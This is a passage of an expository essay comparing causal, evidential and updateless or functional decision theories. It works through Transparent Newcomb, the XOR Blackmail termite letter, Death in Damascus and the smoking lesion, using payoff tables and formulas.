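Schwarz says that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises, and he does not claim to have refuted his opponents. Functional theorists could accept that an agent should choose for the situation she is in, and add that her situation includes a predictor who has anticipated her current reasoning. The two sides would still disagree about what she should treat as depending on her choice.

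### Hypotheticals in which the predictor errs

The main objection to the causal answer is that it relies on a case in which the predictor makes a mistake, though the problem stipulates that he makes none. Suppose a causal agent has termites, receives the letter and refuses to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares ask her what would have happened if she had paid. She answers that she would still have had termites and received the letter, and would have lost another $1,000. But the predictor would then have written to an owner with termites who was going to pay, which he would do only by mistake. A functional agent answers that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and not sent the letter.

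The objection also applies to the payoff table above. Once the letter has arrived, each column contains one outcome that can occur and one that an infallible predictor rules out, and the causal agent compares the two. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, she imagines that predictors known to be perfect fail exactly when she makes her current decision.

The objection is weaker in Transparent Newcomb. If an agent sees a full box and imagines taking both boxes, she is imagining that the predictor made a mistake. But a 99% accurate predictor sometimes makes mistakes, and if she takes both, he has made one. If she sees an empty box, neither choice would show that he was wrong, because he predicted only what she would do if she saw a full one.

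A causal theorist can reply that the agent does not expect the predictor to be wrong, since she believes that if she pays, her house has no termites. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that causal and functional agents have similar beliefs about the actual world in this problem. The causal agent uses the hypothetical to measure what her payment would cause, so she holds fixed whatever it would not change, including the letter and the termites. The difference she calculates, $1,000, is the effect the payment would have on her finances.

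In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis makes the same distinction. He is persuaded by ordinary counterfactuals, such as "if I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand", but not by "back-tracking" ones, in which we change the past to fit a different present. *Two-boxing is irrational* describes this reasoning clearly, although its title states the opposite conclusion. Whether an agent decides to take one box or both, she can say that she would get $1,000 more by taking both than by taking one, which is a comparison of her own options rather than a prediction about how rich one-boxers and two-boxers tend to be.

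The objection also depends on what "infallible" means. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* defines an infallible predictor as one who is certainly *actually* correct. A predictor can meet this definition even if he would have been wrong had the agent acted differently, so the causal agent's hypothetical does not contradict the description of the problem. The objection works only if we also stipulate that he would have been correct whatever she had done, which a causal theorist has no reason to grant. The same paper argues that it is irrational to think a predictor's infallibility makes a difference in Newcomb's problem, and attributes the thought to a well-documented cognitive illusion. If that is right, an agent should treat the infallible letter-writer much like one who is right 99% of the time, whom we can easily imagine making a mistake.

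Schwarz also rejects the calculator comparison, which suggests that a causal agent imagines her body taking one box while her decision procedure outputs "take two". He says that when causal theorists ask what would happen if she took one box, they imagine that her procedure chose one box and that the predictor had expected otherwise, which is possible. He then appeals to English. If an ordinary box is empty and nothing you do can affect its contents, the natural answer to "what would you get if you took it?" is "an empty box". He concedes, crediting the philosopher Terry Horgan, that a back-tracking reading can become available when the predictor is highly reliable, and on that reading you would get a million. This concession weakens the appeal to English in XOR Blackmail, where the predictor is as reliable as he could be. English allows both readings there, so we need another reason to let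 one of them guide the choice.

The best reason to distrust the causal reading comes from a different problem, Death in Damascus. Death, who predicts people perfectly, tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and you will die if you are in the city where he has predicted you will be. In a version that *Cheating Death in Damascus* credits to the philosopher Arif Ahmed, travel is free and a man offers to sell you a truly random coin for $1. Death cannot predict how the coin will land, so letting it decide where you go raises your chance of survival from zero to 50%.

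Let survival be worth $1,000, and let *d* be your probability that Death will be in Damascus. A causal agent holds *d* fixed whatever she imagines doing. Staying is then worth 1,000(1 − *d*) and leaving is worth 1,000*d*, so at least one of them is worth $500 or more. The coin costs $1, so buying it is worth only $499, and she declines. She turns down an even chance of survival while knowing that she will otherwise certainly die. Here her hypotheticals do affect her choice, and they seem to make it worse. In his review of FDT, Schwarz says that most causal theorists would deny that their theory goes wrong in a related case of Ahmed's, but anyone who would buy the coin has a reason to doubt the causal way of holding things fixed.

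This doubt applies less clearly to the termite letter. In Death in Damascus, the causal comparison between staying and leaving depends on *d*, which shifts as the agent makes up her mind. If she is 90% sure that she will stay, leaving looks far better, and the reverse is true once she is sure that she will leave. With the letter, *q* also shifts as she decides, but refusing is always $1,000 better than paying. She therefore never has a reason to reconsider, and she refuses, as Yudkowsky and Soares think she should.

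### The same refusal for a different reason

Causal and functional agents both refuse to pay, but "for very different reasons", as Yudkowsky and Soares stress. A causal agent takes the letter as given and asks what paying $1,000 would achieve now. A functional agent asks what would happen if her decision procedure paid on receiving such letters. She concludes that this would change the circumstances in which she gets a letter, but not whether she has termites.

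For the causal agent, paying is $1,000 worse than refusing, because she already has the letter. By prior value, with a 10% chance of termites, being a payer is only $900 worse, because payers with termites never get a letter and so never pay. In Schwarz's blackmail case, however, the causal agent pays because paying prevents the harm, while the functional agent refuses because a disposition to refuse makes the blackmail less likely.

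## The evidential answer: take both boxes and pay

An evidential agent, unlike a causal agent, considers what her act would reveal about facts she cannot change. This is why she pays when she receives the termite letter. When she sees that the box is full, she takes both boxes, because her choice then reveals nothing more about the money.

### What a full box leaves to learn

In the original Newcomb problem with a 99% predictor, box B is full with probability 0.99 if the evidential agent takes it alone and 0.01 if she takes both. That difference is worth $980,000 in expectation, so she leaves the $1,000. In Transparent Newcomb she has seen that the box is full, so the probability is 1 whichever act she considers, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.

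Her act is now evidence only about whether the predictor was right, since taking both boxes would mean he had made a mistake. But she cares only about money, so whether he was right doesn't affect her choice. His accuracy therefore doesn't enter her calculation, just as it didn't enter the causal agent's. He only has to be capable of error, because otherwise taking both boxes when she sees a full one would have probability zero.

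She also takes both boxes if B is empty, because that gets her $1,000 instead of nothing. A predictor who knows how she reasons will usually leave B empty, so her expected payoff before she looks is only $11,000. If she had compared whole policies at that point, she would have preferred to take only box B when it is full.

### What paying reveals about the house

An agent who has received a letter from an infallible predictor loses $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses. This holds for any prior probability *p* of termites other than 0 or 1.

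With a fallible predictor *p* does matter. Suppose he judges a proportion *r* of payers and of refusers correctly, whatever the state of their houses. A payer with termites gets a letter only if he misjudges her, and a payer without termites only if he judges her correctly. For refusers it is the other way round. The probabilities of termites are then

- P(termites | letter, pay) = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*],
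- P(termites | letter, refuse) = *pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)].

The table gives the results for *p* = 0.1.

| Predictor's accuracy | Chance of termites if she pays | Chance of termites if she refuses | Expected loss if she pays | Expected loss if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 99% | 0.11% | 91.7% | $2,121 | $916,667 |
| 90% | 1.2% | 50% | $13,195 | $500,000 |
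| 51% | 9.6% | 10.4% | $97,457 | $103,659 |
| 50.1% | 9.96% | 10.04% | $100,641 | $100,361 |

The figures for 99% also appeared in the causal agent's table, where the predictor was infallible and the agent had a 1% doubt about her own disposition. A 1% doubt about the predictor has the same effect on the arithmetic.

The evidential agent pays if doing so lowers the probability of termites by more than 0.001, which is the demand divided by the damage. With *p* at 0.1, this happens once the predictor's accuracy exceeds about 50.14%, which is barely better than chance.

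That robustness comes from the small demand. In the stock-market version by Soares and Fallenstein, the researcher demands $100 million and a scandal would lose the agent $150 million, so paying is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of a scandal by more than about 67 percentage points. The agent initially puts that probability at only 0.4%. If the researcher is right 99% of the time, refusing raises it to about 28%, for an expected loss of about $43 million, so an evidential agent refuses. It pays only if his accuracy is above about 99.8%. *Exploiting EDT* (Fallenstein 2014) describes the researcher as "extremely good" at predicting such agents, but its calculation that the agent pays assumes he is never wrong.

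### The case for paying

Suppose 1,000 homeowners would pay and 1,000 would refuse, and 100 houses in each group have termites. A predictor that is 99% accurate sends the letter to 892 of the payers, one of whom has termites, and to 108 of the refusers, 99 of whom do. The payers who get a letter lose $2,121 on average, and the refusers who get one lose $916,667. An evidentialist who has just opened her letter would rather turn out to be one of the payers, so she pays.

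Levinstein and Soares call the correlation between paying and having a sound house spurious, because termites are as common among people who would pay as among people who would not. This is true across all 2,000 homeowners, and those who would pay lose slightly more on average, $100,892 against $100,000. But the agent also knows that she has received a letter. Among people with letters the correlation is very strong, and it would be odd for her to ignore the most relevant thing she has learned. An evidentialist can agree that the correlation exists only because the predictor chose whom to write to, and that paying does not remove termites. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, describes evidentialists as accepting such causal facts but denying that causality matters for practical rationality. Their opponents reply that it is irrational to pay for good news one cannot bring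 about.

Unlike a causal agent, an evidential agent also never has to imagine an infallible predictor making a mistake. She compares only the cases that can occur, which are paying when the house is sound and refusing when it has termites.

There is a further argument from consistency. Add $1,001,000 to each of the four outcomes that the agent faces once the letter has arrived:

| | No termites | Termites |
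|---|---|---|
| Pay | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Refuse | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of the original Newcomb's problem with the same sum added to every outcome. Paying corresponds to one-boxing, and a sound house to the million. Adding a constant cannot change which act has the highest expected utility, so anyone who takes one box *because* it is evidence that the million is there has the same reason to pay. Fallenstein says that the letter exploits the mechanism that makes evidential agents one-box. Anyone who wants to take one box but refuse the letter-writer needs a different reason for one-boxing.

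But an evidential agent does not welcome the letter. Abram Demski, commenting on Fallenstein's post, pointed out that if she learned of the scheme in time, she would have such letters sent to her spam folder. With an infallible predictor and a 10% chance of termites, she would pay up to $900 for the filter, because her willingness to pay when a letter arrives costs her that much on average. In reply, Fallenstein compared her to a causal agent on the way to Newcomb's problem, who would buy a potion that left it unable to lift more than one box, if it could drink the potion before the predictor examined it. Each agent would pay to stop itself from making a choice that its theory will later require.

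### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Some evidentialists try to avoid paying by using a method they developed before the letter problem, for cases such as the smoking lesion problem, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms published in 1980. In its imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares value smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000. If smokers have the lesion and abstainers do not, abstaining is worth $990,000 under EDT and smoking is worth $11,000, the same as one-boxing and two-boxing. The evidential agent therefore abstains, although this does nothing to protect her.

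According to the tickle defence, she has overlooked something she knows about herself. Suppose the lesion influences her choice only by giving her an urge to smoke, and she notices the urge (the "tickle"). Her chance of cancer is then 99% whether or not she gives in, so smoking is worth $11,000 and abstaining $10,000, and she smokes. Knowledge of the urge *screens off* her act from the cancer, meaning that once she knows about the urge, her act provides no further information about her health.

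The philosopher Ellery Eells extended this idea to cases without a noticeable urge. He argued that a common cause can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. Let *T* be a full description of those beliefs and desires, which later authors call a metatickle. As Khan sets out the argument, once the agent knows *T*, the common cause makes her act no more or less likely. Probabilistic independence runs in both directions, so her act makes the common cause no more or less likely either, and

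P(state | act, *T*) = P(state | *T*).

An evidential agent who knows *T* gives each state the same probability whichever act they consider, as a causal agent does, so they take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, quotes Lewis's reply that the defence works for fully rational agents, but that decision theory should also guide people who do not know their own minds. Huttegger finds this a weak complaint, since causal decision theory also makes demands that real people cannot meet. The Popcorn Problem in Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) shows a more serious limit. You want popcorn but are nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. You also believe that the cinema flashes a subliminal signal when there is popcorn, and that you will go to the lobby only if the signal prompts you. Going is then a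 strong sign that there is popcorn, so it looks best under EDT. As you become convinced that you are going, you also become convinced that there is popcorn. Even if your act eventually carries no further information, you end up going to the lobby when you had good reason to think there was no popcorn. Screening off leads to the causal answer only if one act dominates. Refusing dominates in XOR Blackmail, so the only question there is whether self-knowledge screens off the act.

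Fallenstein and Soares designed the letter to avoid the weaknesses of the smoking lesion. Fallenstein had long doubted that it was a good argument against EDT, since an artificial agent would know what it wanted, take that into account and smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and recommend that philosophers abandon the problem. They object that its agent has to choose without knowing her own desires, and that if she lives among other evidential agents, none of them smokes and the correlation she fears does not exist. They maintain that the letter has neither defect, and that an evidential agent pays even if she knows herself perfectly.

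### Ratifiability, and what the predictor tracks

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same claim about a related refinement by Richard Jeffrey. An act is *ratifiable* if, supposing the agent has finally decided on it, no other act looks better to her. Jeffrey's slogan, which Sobel quotes, is "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." To apply the test, we must separate a decision from the act that normally follows it. Someone who has decided to pay may still fail to, because she has a stroke or a truck hits her on the way to the bank. We can then ask what it would mean if an agent who had decided to pay did not.

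The answer depends on what the predictor is good at predicting. He might predict her *decision* by working through her beliefs, desires and reasoning, in which case he would not foresee a stroke. Or he might predict her *act*, even when it results from a stroke or a slip. Suppose he is never wrong about whichever he predicts. The table shows how much an agent with the letter loses by each act, given what she has decided.

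| | Predictor tracks the decision | Predictor tracks the act |
|---|---|---|
| **Has decided to pay** | pays: $1,000; does not pay: $0 | pays: $1,000; does not pay: $1,000,000 |
| **Has decided to refuse** | pays: $1,001,000; does not pay: $1,000,000 | pays: $1,000; does not pay: $1,000,000 |

If he tracks her decision, paying is not ratifiable. An agent who has decided to pay can infer from the letter that her house has no termites. That would still be true if she accidentally failed to pay, and she would keep her money, so she would prefer not to pay. An agent who has decided to refuse can infer that she has termites, and if she paid by accident she would lose the money as well. Refusing is therefore the only ratifiable choice, and Jeffrey's test gives the causal answer. The tickle defence succeeds for the same reason, since an agent who knows what she has decided, and why, knows everything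 about herself that the predictor used.

If the predictor tracks her act, the verdict reverses. Whatever she has decided, her house is sound if she pays and has termites if she doesn't. Paying is then the only ratifiable choice, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, and self-knowledge does not help. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains this by the perfect correlation between the act and the outcome. It also restates the letter as a smoking case, in which an all-knowing predictor announces that the agent has the lesion if and only if she will smoke. Given that correlation, the explanation is right, because if refusing makes termites certain, no further fact compatible with her refusing can make them less than certain. But a predictor who is perfect about decisions produces a perfect correlation with acts only if slips are impossible, and then the ratifiability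 test has no case to consider in which she decides one thing and does another.

The wording of the problem favours the reading on which the predictor tracks whether the agent pays, rather than whether she decides to pay. His letter refers to what the agent is "going to" do, and Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that what he writes is true. Suppose he tracked decisions and wrote to an owner with a sound house who had decided to pay, but a stroke then prevented her from paying. Neither condition in his letter would hold, so the letter would be false. For his letters always to be true, he must also foresee events, such as strokes, that prevent people from carrying out their decisions.

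Yudkowsky and Soares's general account of prediction instead suggests a predictor who tracks decisions. They describe him as building a model of the agent and reading off what the model does, and their example of something that can break the match is a cosmic ray striking a calculator. Such a predictor could also have an excellent record with acts. If one decision in a thousand miscarries, he is right about 99.9% of acts without ever foreseeing a slip, so the agent could not tell from his record alone which kind of predictor he was. Yudkowsky and Soares call it a trivial exercise to replace their infallible predictor with a fallible one. That is true for the unrefined theory, as the table of accuracies above confirms, but for the refinements the result depends on where the errors come from.

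They also accept that both refinements lead to two-boxing in the original Newcomb's problem. Ratification has this effect only if Newcomb's predictor tracks the decision. If he tracks the act, an agent who has decided to take one box expects that box to be empty if she ends up taking both, so one-boxing is ratifiable and two-boxing is not. Since the payoffs in the two problems match, a refined evidential agent who makes the same assumption about both predictors either takes two boxes and refuses to pay, or takes one box and pays. The claim that the refinements work against Newcomb's predictor but fail against the letter-writer therefore relies on different assumptions about what each one tracks.

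An act-tracking letter-writer is strange but possible, like a case of Bas van Fraassen's that Sobel discusses. In that case, whatever might stop one of two prisoners from carrying out his decision would probably stop the other too. Ratifiability then leads each to stay silent, although confessing dominates. Sobel doubts that such a link is plausible, since a truck that hits one prisoner is unlikely to hit the other. But he grants that it is possible, which is enough to show that ratifiability doesn't always give the causal answer.

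Even against a decision-tracking predictor, the agent has to acquire the self-knowledge by deliberating, and her deliberation may stop before she is certain what she will do. Huttegger describes a model by Skyrms in which an evidential agent in Newcomb's problem repeatedly recalculates and shifts towards whichever act currently looks better. Her act becomes less informative as she grows surer of it. From an undecided start, she moves towards one-boxing until the evidence it provides is worth exactly the $1,000 she would give up. She stops there, nearly certain that she will one-box. With the same payoffs, the agent with the letter would stop just short of certainty that she will pay.

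Huttegger proposes that she keep deliberating as long as her act still carries information, even if both acts look equally good. If she keeps examining her own attitudes until the correlation disappears, she ends up taking both boxes, and by the same reasoning she would refuse to pay. He allows an exception for an agent who believes that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can discover herself. A letter-writer who foresees her slips would be such a predictor. So under the refined theory, whether she should pay depends on what she believes about the predictor, while under the plain theory she should pay either way.

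How he makes his forecast may also matter. If he simulates the agent, she cannot tell whether she is the homeowner or the simulation, because a simulation that could tell would be useless for predicting her. Treutlein (2017) argues in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* that this uncertainty can considerably change the answers decision theories give, and that the reasoning becomes "more updateless" because the agent no longer knows her position in the story.

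### An agent who is certain of her act

All of these calculations assume that the agent gives each act a nonzero probability. If she is certain that she will refuse, calculating the expected utility of paying would require dividing by zero, so it is undefined. She refuses because she has nothing to compare refusing with. If she is certain that she will pay, the expected utility of refusing is undefined, and she pays for the same reason.

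Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an evidential agent with extreme enough expectations about her own choice can be made to do anything, building on a point that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn made in 1977. If she is certain that she will take $1 when offered a choice of $1 or $100, she takes the $1. In Transparent Newcomb, an evidential agent who is certain that she will take only one box on seeing it full will do so, contrary to the usual verdict. In XOR Blackmail, one who is certain that she will refuse the letter-writer keeps her money, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider such certainty the only way to stop her from paying. They add, following James Joyce, that a theory can hardly be the correct account of rational choice if its followers do well only after someone else has worked out the best act and convinced them that they will perform it.

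The usual reply is that nobody should be completely certain of her own behaviour, since a cosmic ray might always strike her brain. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a case in which this uncertainty makes matters worse. The agent is again choosing between $1 and $100, and she is almost sure that she will take the $1. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. Given her expectations, taking the $100 would almost certainly mean that a ray had struck her, for a net loss of $900. So she takes the $1, as she expected. Ratifiability does not rule this out, because each choice looks best if she supposes she has decided on it.

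Soares and Fallenstein think the difficulty is especially pressing for a deterministic agent with an accurate description of itself, which would give probability zero to every act it was not going to perform. Making the agent artificially uncertain about itself would make the calculation possible again, but they find that unsatisfactory. Some philosophers doubt that an agent can assign any probabilities to her own acts while deliberating about them. Huttegger sets that debate aside and handles the probability-zero case by continuity with nearby cases, in which the act has a small positive probability.

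This method restores the verdict that she should pay an infallible act-tracking letter-writer. An agent who gives paying a probability of one in a billion still calculates a loss of $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses. The comparison disappears only if that probability is exactly zero. It would be strange if the verdict depended on whether she was completely certain of refusing or only almost certain. An agent who understood the calculation also could not stay almost certain of refusing, because by that calculation she should pay.

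Demski considered an agent designed to avoid this gap. The agent follows a "chicken rule". If it can prove which act it will perform, it performs a different one. Otherwise, it chooses by conditional expected utility. It can therefore never prove in advance that it will pay. It also lacks the self-knowledge that the tickle defence requires, but it still knows that the researcher has predicted it correctly. Demski concluded that this agent would pay.

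## The updateless answer: take one box and refuse to pay

An updateless agent who sees that box B is full takes only that box, and she refuses to pay when the termite letter arrives. In both cases she chooses the response with the highest expected value under her prior.

Philosophers and AI researchers arrived at theories of this kind in different ways. The main versions give the same answers to both problems but differ on what the agent is choosing and how her choice is connected to the prediction.

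### Plans and programs

Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, began with agents who would do better if they could bind themselves. In an example from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. Each piece is worth eating whatever she does about the others, but she will lose her place in Eden if she eats infinitely many. Under standard decision theory she accepts every piece. The three philosophers blamed this on Eve's inability to bind herself to stop, not on the theory. Meacham disagrees, because an Eve who could bind herself would have extra options and so would face a different problem.

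He then constructs a theory for agents who cannot bind themselves. Such an agent considers complete plans, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem she might face, and does what the best plan prescribes. The value of a plan is

the sum, over all possible worlds *w*, of C₀(*w*, if plan) × U₀(*w*),

where C₀ and U₀ are the probabilities and utilities she started out with. She does what she would have bound herself to do, but she needs no willpower or foresight and never has to have made a commitment. Meacham's preprint calls this committal decision theory, and later writers know it as cohesive decision theory. The "if" can be causal or evidential, so the theory has two versions. Meacham does not present one-boxing as one of its attractions. He lists taking one box from two transparent ones among the evidential version's counterintuitive consequences.

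In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai proposed what became UDT, modeling the agent as a computer program called S. The program takes an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. It compares possible outputs by their consequences everywhere the same computation matters, since any program that calls S on X as a subroutine will receive Y, and any program logically equivalent to S will also return Y. Dai treats the physical world as one large program that runs S, and S assigns probabilities to which program that is.

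We can write Transparent Newcomb as a short program of this kind. It computes S's output on the input "full" and fills box B if that output is "one box". Then it runs S on what the box shows and pays out. S's output on "full" therefore determines what the agent does with a full box and, through the forecast, whether she gets one.

S never explicitly updates its probabilities on X. Dai uses an urn of five red and five white balls to show that S can still learn. Before each draw, S states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is higher the more probability it gave to the color drawn. After one red ball the best output is 4/9, the same as updating would give. S's output for "one red ball so far" affects the score only in runs that start with a red ball, so S can ignore all other runs when choosing it. But in Transparent Newcomb, the output for "full" also matters in runs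 where the box ends up empty, because the predictor considered that output when deciding not to fill it. An updateless agent includes those runs in her calculation, while an agent who updates on seeing a full box does not.

In Dai's first version, S looks for the best output for only the input it has received, X. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes a later version, in which S finds the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs and then returns the output that mapping assigns to X. The change makes no difference in Transparent Newcomb, because taking one box when B is full is best whatever the agent would do if B were empty.

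### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares model FDT on CDT. A causal agent imagines a different act and its effects, while a functional agent imagines a different output of her decision procedure and whatever *subjunctively* depends on that output, meaning whatever would differ if the output did.

Causal dependence is one kind of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies a calculator's display, what she writes depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. Two calculators on opposite sides of the universe might have no causal connection, but if they are working on the same sum, both displays depend on the same arithmetic. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other, since buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one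 in Tokyo.

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, argues that an ordinary causal graph leaves such links out. Suppose we know the exact initial states of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both about to multiply 123 by 456. By the usual rules for causal graphs, once we know everything that leads up to two events, learning about one should not change what we expect of the other. But if we learn that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, we conclude that the Venus one does too, because we knew all the physical facts but had not worked out the product. Yudkowsky concludes that the graph needs a node for the result of the computation, with arrows to both displays.

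A functional agent includes a node like this for her own decision procedure, with one arrow running to her act and another to the predictor's forecast. The predictor need not run a copy of her. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Death could look her up in a reliable appointment book, and the entry would still depend on how she reasons. But the forecast must depend on her procedure in some way. Levinstein and Soares imagine a predictor for the original Newcomb's problem who goes only by eye colour, in a world where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed functional agent who knew this would take both boxes, because no output of her procedure would change her eye colour or the forecast based on it.

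### The formula

After observing *x*, the agent picks the act *a* with the highest value of

- E[U | do(act = *a*), *x*] under CDT,
- E[U | do(F(*x*) = *a*)] under FDT,

where F(*x*) is the output of her decision procedure when its input is *x*. (The procedure's inputs also include her probabilities and her graph.)

Unlike a CDT agent, an FDT agent intervenes on the output of her procedure instead of on her act, and she does not condition on *x*. Her observation determines only which output she intervenes on. If she sees a full box, she compares possible values of F(full), and if she sees an empty one, she compares possible values of F(empty). In both cases, her calculation still includes the possibilities that her observation rules out.

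The formula is circular in a way, since F is the procedure that evaluates it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is harmless, because an agent can represent the output of her procedure with a variable before she knows its value.

### In front of a full box

Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent sees that B is full. She first supposes that F(full) is "one box".

- With probability 0.99 the predictor forecasts this correctly and fills B. She takes it alone and gets $1,000,000.
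- With probability 0.01 he gets her wrong and leaves B empty. Her act then comes from F(empty), about which she has made no supposition. If *q* is the probability that she takes both boxes on seeing B empty, she expects $1,000*q*.

The total is $990,000 + $10*q*. Next she supposes that F(full) is "both boxes".

- With probability 0.01 the predictor gets her wrong and fills B, and she takes $1,001,000.
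- With probability 0.99 he is right and leaves B empty, and she again expects $1,000*q*.

This comes to $10,010 + $990*q*, so she takes one box whatever *q* is. The predictor's accuracy dropped out of the causal and evidential calculations, but it determines the choice here. If it were below about 50.03%, a functional agent would take both boxes too.

Yudkowsky and Soares call it remarkable that an agent looking at a full box imagines that, if she took both boxes, she would probably be looking at an empty one, and their calculation depends on this. One of their formulas for this case still conditions on the box being full, but their sums include the cases in which it is empty, as their general formula requires.

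A functional agent who sees that the box is full believes that it is full, and she doesn't think that her choice sends a signal into the past. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish such beliefs from the hypotheticals she uses to compare options, which they liken to notes on scratch paper. They use the same distinction to explain why she doesn't take the extra $1,000, even if she is sure that she is a one-boxer and that the million is therefore there. To imagine taking it, she has to imagine that her procedure gives a different output, and the predictor would have forecast that output instead.

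### With the letter in hand

When the termite letter arrives, she intervenes on F(letter). This affects the forecast, and so whether the letter comes, but it doesn't affect the termites. Their probability *p* is therefore the same whether she supposes that F(letter) is "pay" or "refuse". Because she has not conditioned on receiving the letter, *p* is also the same as before it came, and so are her expected losses. With an infallible predictor, they are 1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*) if F(letter) is "pay" and 1,000,000*p* if it is "refuse".

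The preprint of *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives a different expected loss for paying: 1,001,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). This formula includes the $1,000 payment even when she has termites and, as a payer, gets no letter. With *p* at 0.1, it gives a loss of $101,000 instead of $100,900.

This slip does not change the verdict. Refusing is better by $1,000 times the probability that a payer receives a letter, so it is better whenever that probability is above zero, whether or not the predictor ever makes mistakes. The preprint's formula in effect sets the probability to 1. This puts the cost of paying at $1,000, the causal agent's figure, instead of $900, and so hides how functional and causal reasoning differ.

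FDT sometimes recommends paying a blackmailer. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with a computer program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within a day. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the agents who would refuse. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses, even when the program is already running and the agent knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. If the error rate were above 0.1%, the agent would pay. (The paper's example of such a rate, 0.011%, should evidently be 0.11%.) The agent would not pay the writer of the termite letter at any error rate, because the agent's decision procedure does not affect whether there are termites.

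### Whether to update, and which dependence to count

FDT departs from CDT in two ways, and an agent could accept one without the other. MacDermott and colleagues treat them as separate questions. The first is whether the agent updates on her observation and then chooses an act, or chooses a policy without updating. The second is what she allows to vary with her choice: everything correlated with it, only what it causes, or both what it causes and what follows from it logically. Combining the answers gives six theories. MacDermott and colleagues give the verdicts on Transparent Newcomb, and the verdicts on XOR Blackmail follow from the calculations below.

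| | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Updates, then chooses an act** | both boxes; pay (EDT) | both boxes; refuse (CDT) | both boxes; pay or refuse, depending on how she updates |
| **Chooses a policy without updating** | one box; refuse | one box if the policy can still affect the prediction, otherwise both; refuse | one box; refuse (FDT) |

An evidential agent who chooses among policies gives both updateless answers. Before she sees the boxes, a policy of leaving the $1,000 is strong evidence that box B is full. A policy of paying the letter-writer is no evidence about termites, which are equally common among payers and refusers, and it would probably lose her $1,000, so she refuses. An ordinary evidential agent pays because she both treats acts as evidence and updates on the letter, and she would refuse if she did only one of these.

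MacDermott and colleagues think that evidential choice among policies is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. They expect the two to disagree only about problems that may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion. But we can easily construct a similar disagreement with termites. Suppose that conscientious people both maintain their houses and honour demands for money, so that payers are slightly less likely to have termites to begin with. With *p* near 0.1, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of termites would be enough for the evidential agent to prefer a policy of paying. A functional agent would ignore this difference, because her decision procedure does not affect how well the house is maintained.

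A causal agent who chooses among policies also refuses to pay, since no policy affects the termites and a policy of paying can only cost her money. Her answer to Transparent Newcomb depends on when she chooses her policy. MacDermott and colleagues draw an arrow from the agent's policy to the prediction, which leads her to take one box. That arrow is right if choosing a policy means settling a disposition that the predictor will later examine. If he has already made his forecast, though, her choice can't affect it. Let *s* be the probability that B is full. Always taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 + $1,000,000*s*, which is more than any policy that leaves the $1,000 behind when B is full, as long as *s* is above zero.

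Meacham makes the same point about the original Newcomb problem by supposing that the predictor made his forecast before the agent was born. Even if she binds herself at the first opportunity, she is too late to influence him, so a causal agent takes both boxes. Using the beliefs she had at the start of her life, or those she ought to have with no evidence at all, would not change this, because her plan would still not cause the forecast.

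Soares and Fallenstein show that an artificial agent could meet this difficulty in practice. In their Retro Blackmail problem, a researcher uses an agent's original source code to predict whether it would pay him $100 million to deactivate a virus that would otherwise cost it $150 million. Before he decides whether to release the virus, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay. A causal agent declines, because the rewrite would not affect the old code the researcher is studying, and the rewritten agent would lose an extra $50 million if he released the virus anyway. If it were certain that its modelled copy would also decline, it would even pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten. Choosing whole policies does not solve this as long as the agent counts only causal effects. Under UDT and FDT the agent refuses to pay, because the old code and the running program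 implement the same procedure, regardless of which came first.

### Why timeless decision theory takes one box

Before FDT, Yudkowsky developed timeless decision theory (TDT). A TDT agent also chooses as if she controlled the output of her computation wherever anyone runs or simulates it, but she updates on what she has seen. One would therefore expect her to take both boxes when she sees that B is full, but Yudkowsky includes Parfit's Hitchhiker among the problems that TDT solves. In that solution, the traveller pays the driver after she is safely in town, which is just like leaving the $1,000 after seeing that B is full.

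The order of her steps explains this. She first updates, and concludes that B is full. Then she supposes that her procedure's output is "both boxes" and recalculates everything that depends on it. That includes the contents of B, which depend on the output through the forecast, even though she has just seen them. In her hypothetical, the predictor expected her to take both boxes and left B empty. She therefore compares about $1,000 for taking both with about $1,000,000 for taking one.

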